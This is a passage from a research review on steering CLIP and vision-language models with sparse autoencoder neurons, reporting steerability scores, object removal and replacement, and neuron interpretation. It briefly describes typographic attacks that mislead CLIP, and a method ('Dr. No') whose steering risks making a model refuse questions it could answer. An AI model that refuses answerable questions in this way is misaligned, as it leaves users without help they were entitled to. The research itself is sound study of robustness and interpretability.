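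How well a concept steers may also depend on the model that receives the tokens. Kulkarni and colleagues steered an image generator, UnCLIP, with neurons for 1,329 concepts that they had also tested on LLaVA. The correlation between a concept's steerability in the two models was 0.06. The two systems use different CLIP models and layers, which may explain some of the mismatch. But MS is computed without using the receiving model, so it can't predict whether a neuron will steer LLaVA better than UnCLIP.

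The practical solution is to test neurons by steering them. Kulkarni and colleagues do this in their method, which removes neurons with low combined scores and adds the new concept neurons. It raises average steerability from 0.203 to 0.250. Most of that gain comes from the removals, since the original neurons that remain average 0.252 and the new ones average 0.219.

### Steering CLIP's own classifications

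Researchers can also steer CLIP without a language model. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Sonia Joseph and colleagues set one SAE neuron to a high value on all patches and measured how CLIP's probabilities shifted across a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score adds up the squared changes. The score is close to 1 if all the probability moves to one word, and about 1/n if it spreads evenly over n words.

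Of 12,000 neurons tested in a late layer, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.10, and about 100, including a "dragon" neuron, moved nearly all the probability to a single word. An "apache" neuron spread its effect over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

This score doesn't measure monosemanticity either. A neuron that split the probability between "carrot" and "organization" would score 0.5, while one that spread it evenly over five words for helicopters would score 0.2. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest also measuring how closely related the promoted words are.

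They found that SAE neurons could reach about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with 50 for CLIP's raw neurons. This gives users more concepts to choose from, but the advantage comes from having more neurons. They sampled a quarter of each set, or roughly 12,000 SAE neurons and 192 raw ones, so the raw neurons reached more words per neuron. The share of steerable neurons was similar in the two sets.

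Suppressing neurons had mixed results on practical tasks. In gender classification of celebrity portraits, suppressing blondeness raised accuracy in the worst-performing group only from 77.8% to 81.1%. All the reported accuracies for this group are multiples of 1/180, so it probably contains 180 portraits, which would mean six more were classified correctly. Joseph and colleagues also picked the best result from many combinations of layer and SAE. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, accuracy in the worst group rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%.

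The results are much better for typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture to mislead CLIP. Removing the neurons that respond to writing raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on one test set, and by 4 to 6 points on two others, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. This meant removing 495 of 49,152 neurons, so it doesn't show that a single neuron controls how CLIP handles text.

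Choosing the right neurons is a recurring difficulty. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) strengthens every SAE neuron active on an image to help CLIP classify it without labels. It reports that selecting the relevant neurons with ideal information works better still, so the useful neurons exist but are hard to identify. It also warns that steering can reduce accuracy when the SAE reconstructs the images poorly.

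### Changing several neurons, or only some patches

Several studies from 2026 steer more than one neuron at a time. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains a CLIP model whose own embeddings are sparse and connects it to a language model. To replace one object with another in the answer, it sets the strongest neurons for the first object to zero and raises those for the second. The effect grows in proportion to how many neurons are changed and by how much. *SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, so that neurons for "truck" and "jeep" can be grouped under "vehicle" and steered together. This could help when an SAE has split a concept across many neurons.

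In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Kravets, Li and colleagues steer individual objects instead of the whole image. They train the projector so that an existing SAE for the language model can reconstruct the visual tokens, which lets them use neurons that already have text labels. They then add or subtract a neuron's direction only on the patches that show the object. Compared with the best methods that steer the vision encoder, they report improvements of 35% in removing objects and 47% in replacing them.

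This approach depends on the image encoder keeping information about an object in the patches where the object appears. With a small Gemma language model, the patch that most activated an object's concept lay within the object's bounding box 93% of the time for DINOv2 but 20% for CLIP. CLIP did better with larger language models but stayed well behind DINOv2. Pach and colleagues avoid the problem by changing all the patches, so their method can't turn just one of two cats into a dog.

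Steering can also affect behaviour that has little to do with particular objects. *Dr. No* (2026) uses SAE neurons inside a multimodal model to make it decline questions it can't answer from the image. The method has to balance this against the risk of making the model refuse questions it would have answered correctly.

Side effects are hard to predict in all these cases. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tested 300 SAE neurons in each of four language models. Screening them beforehand led to cleaner steering, but the best predictor differed from model to model. If the same is true of multimodal models, no single score, including MS, is likely to identify the best neurons to steer in all of them.

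### Steering to find out what a neuron means

Changing a neuron can help clarify its concept even when the neuron is no use for controlling the model. Gu and colleagues found pairs of neurons that were active on nearly the same images and regions but represented different properties, such as whether a pattern was present and how dense it was. Such neurons would have similar monosemanticity scores. To tell them apart, the researchers raised or lowered each neuron's activation and used a separate decoder to turn the edited patch tokens back into a picture.

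They tested whether these pictures helped GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, predict which of two new photographs activated a neuron more strongly. The table shows its accuracy for SAEs trained on DINOv3. Guessing would give 50%.

| Evidence about the neuron | Bird photographs (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strongly activating and edited images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
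| Strongly and weakly activating images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The edited pictures raised accuracy by about 2 points on birds, where neurons often differ in fine details, but lowered it on ImageNet. Weakly activating photographs helped more on both and are much easier to obtain. Pach and colleagues showed their annotators only strongly activating images, so adding weakly activating ones would be an easy way to give people a better idea of what each neuron represents.
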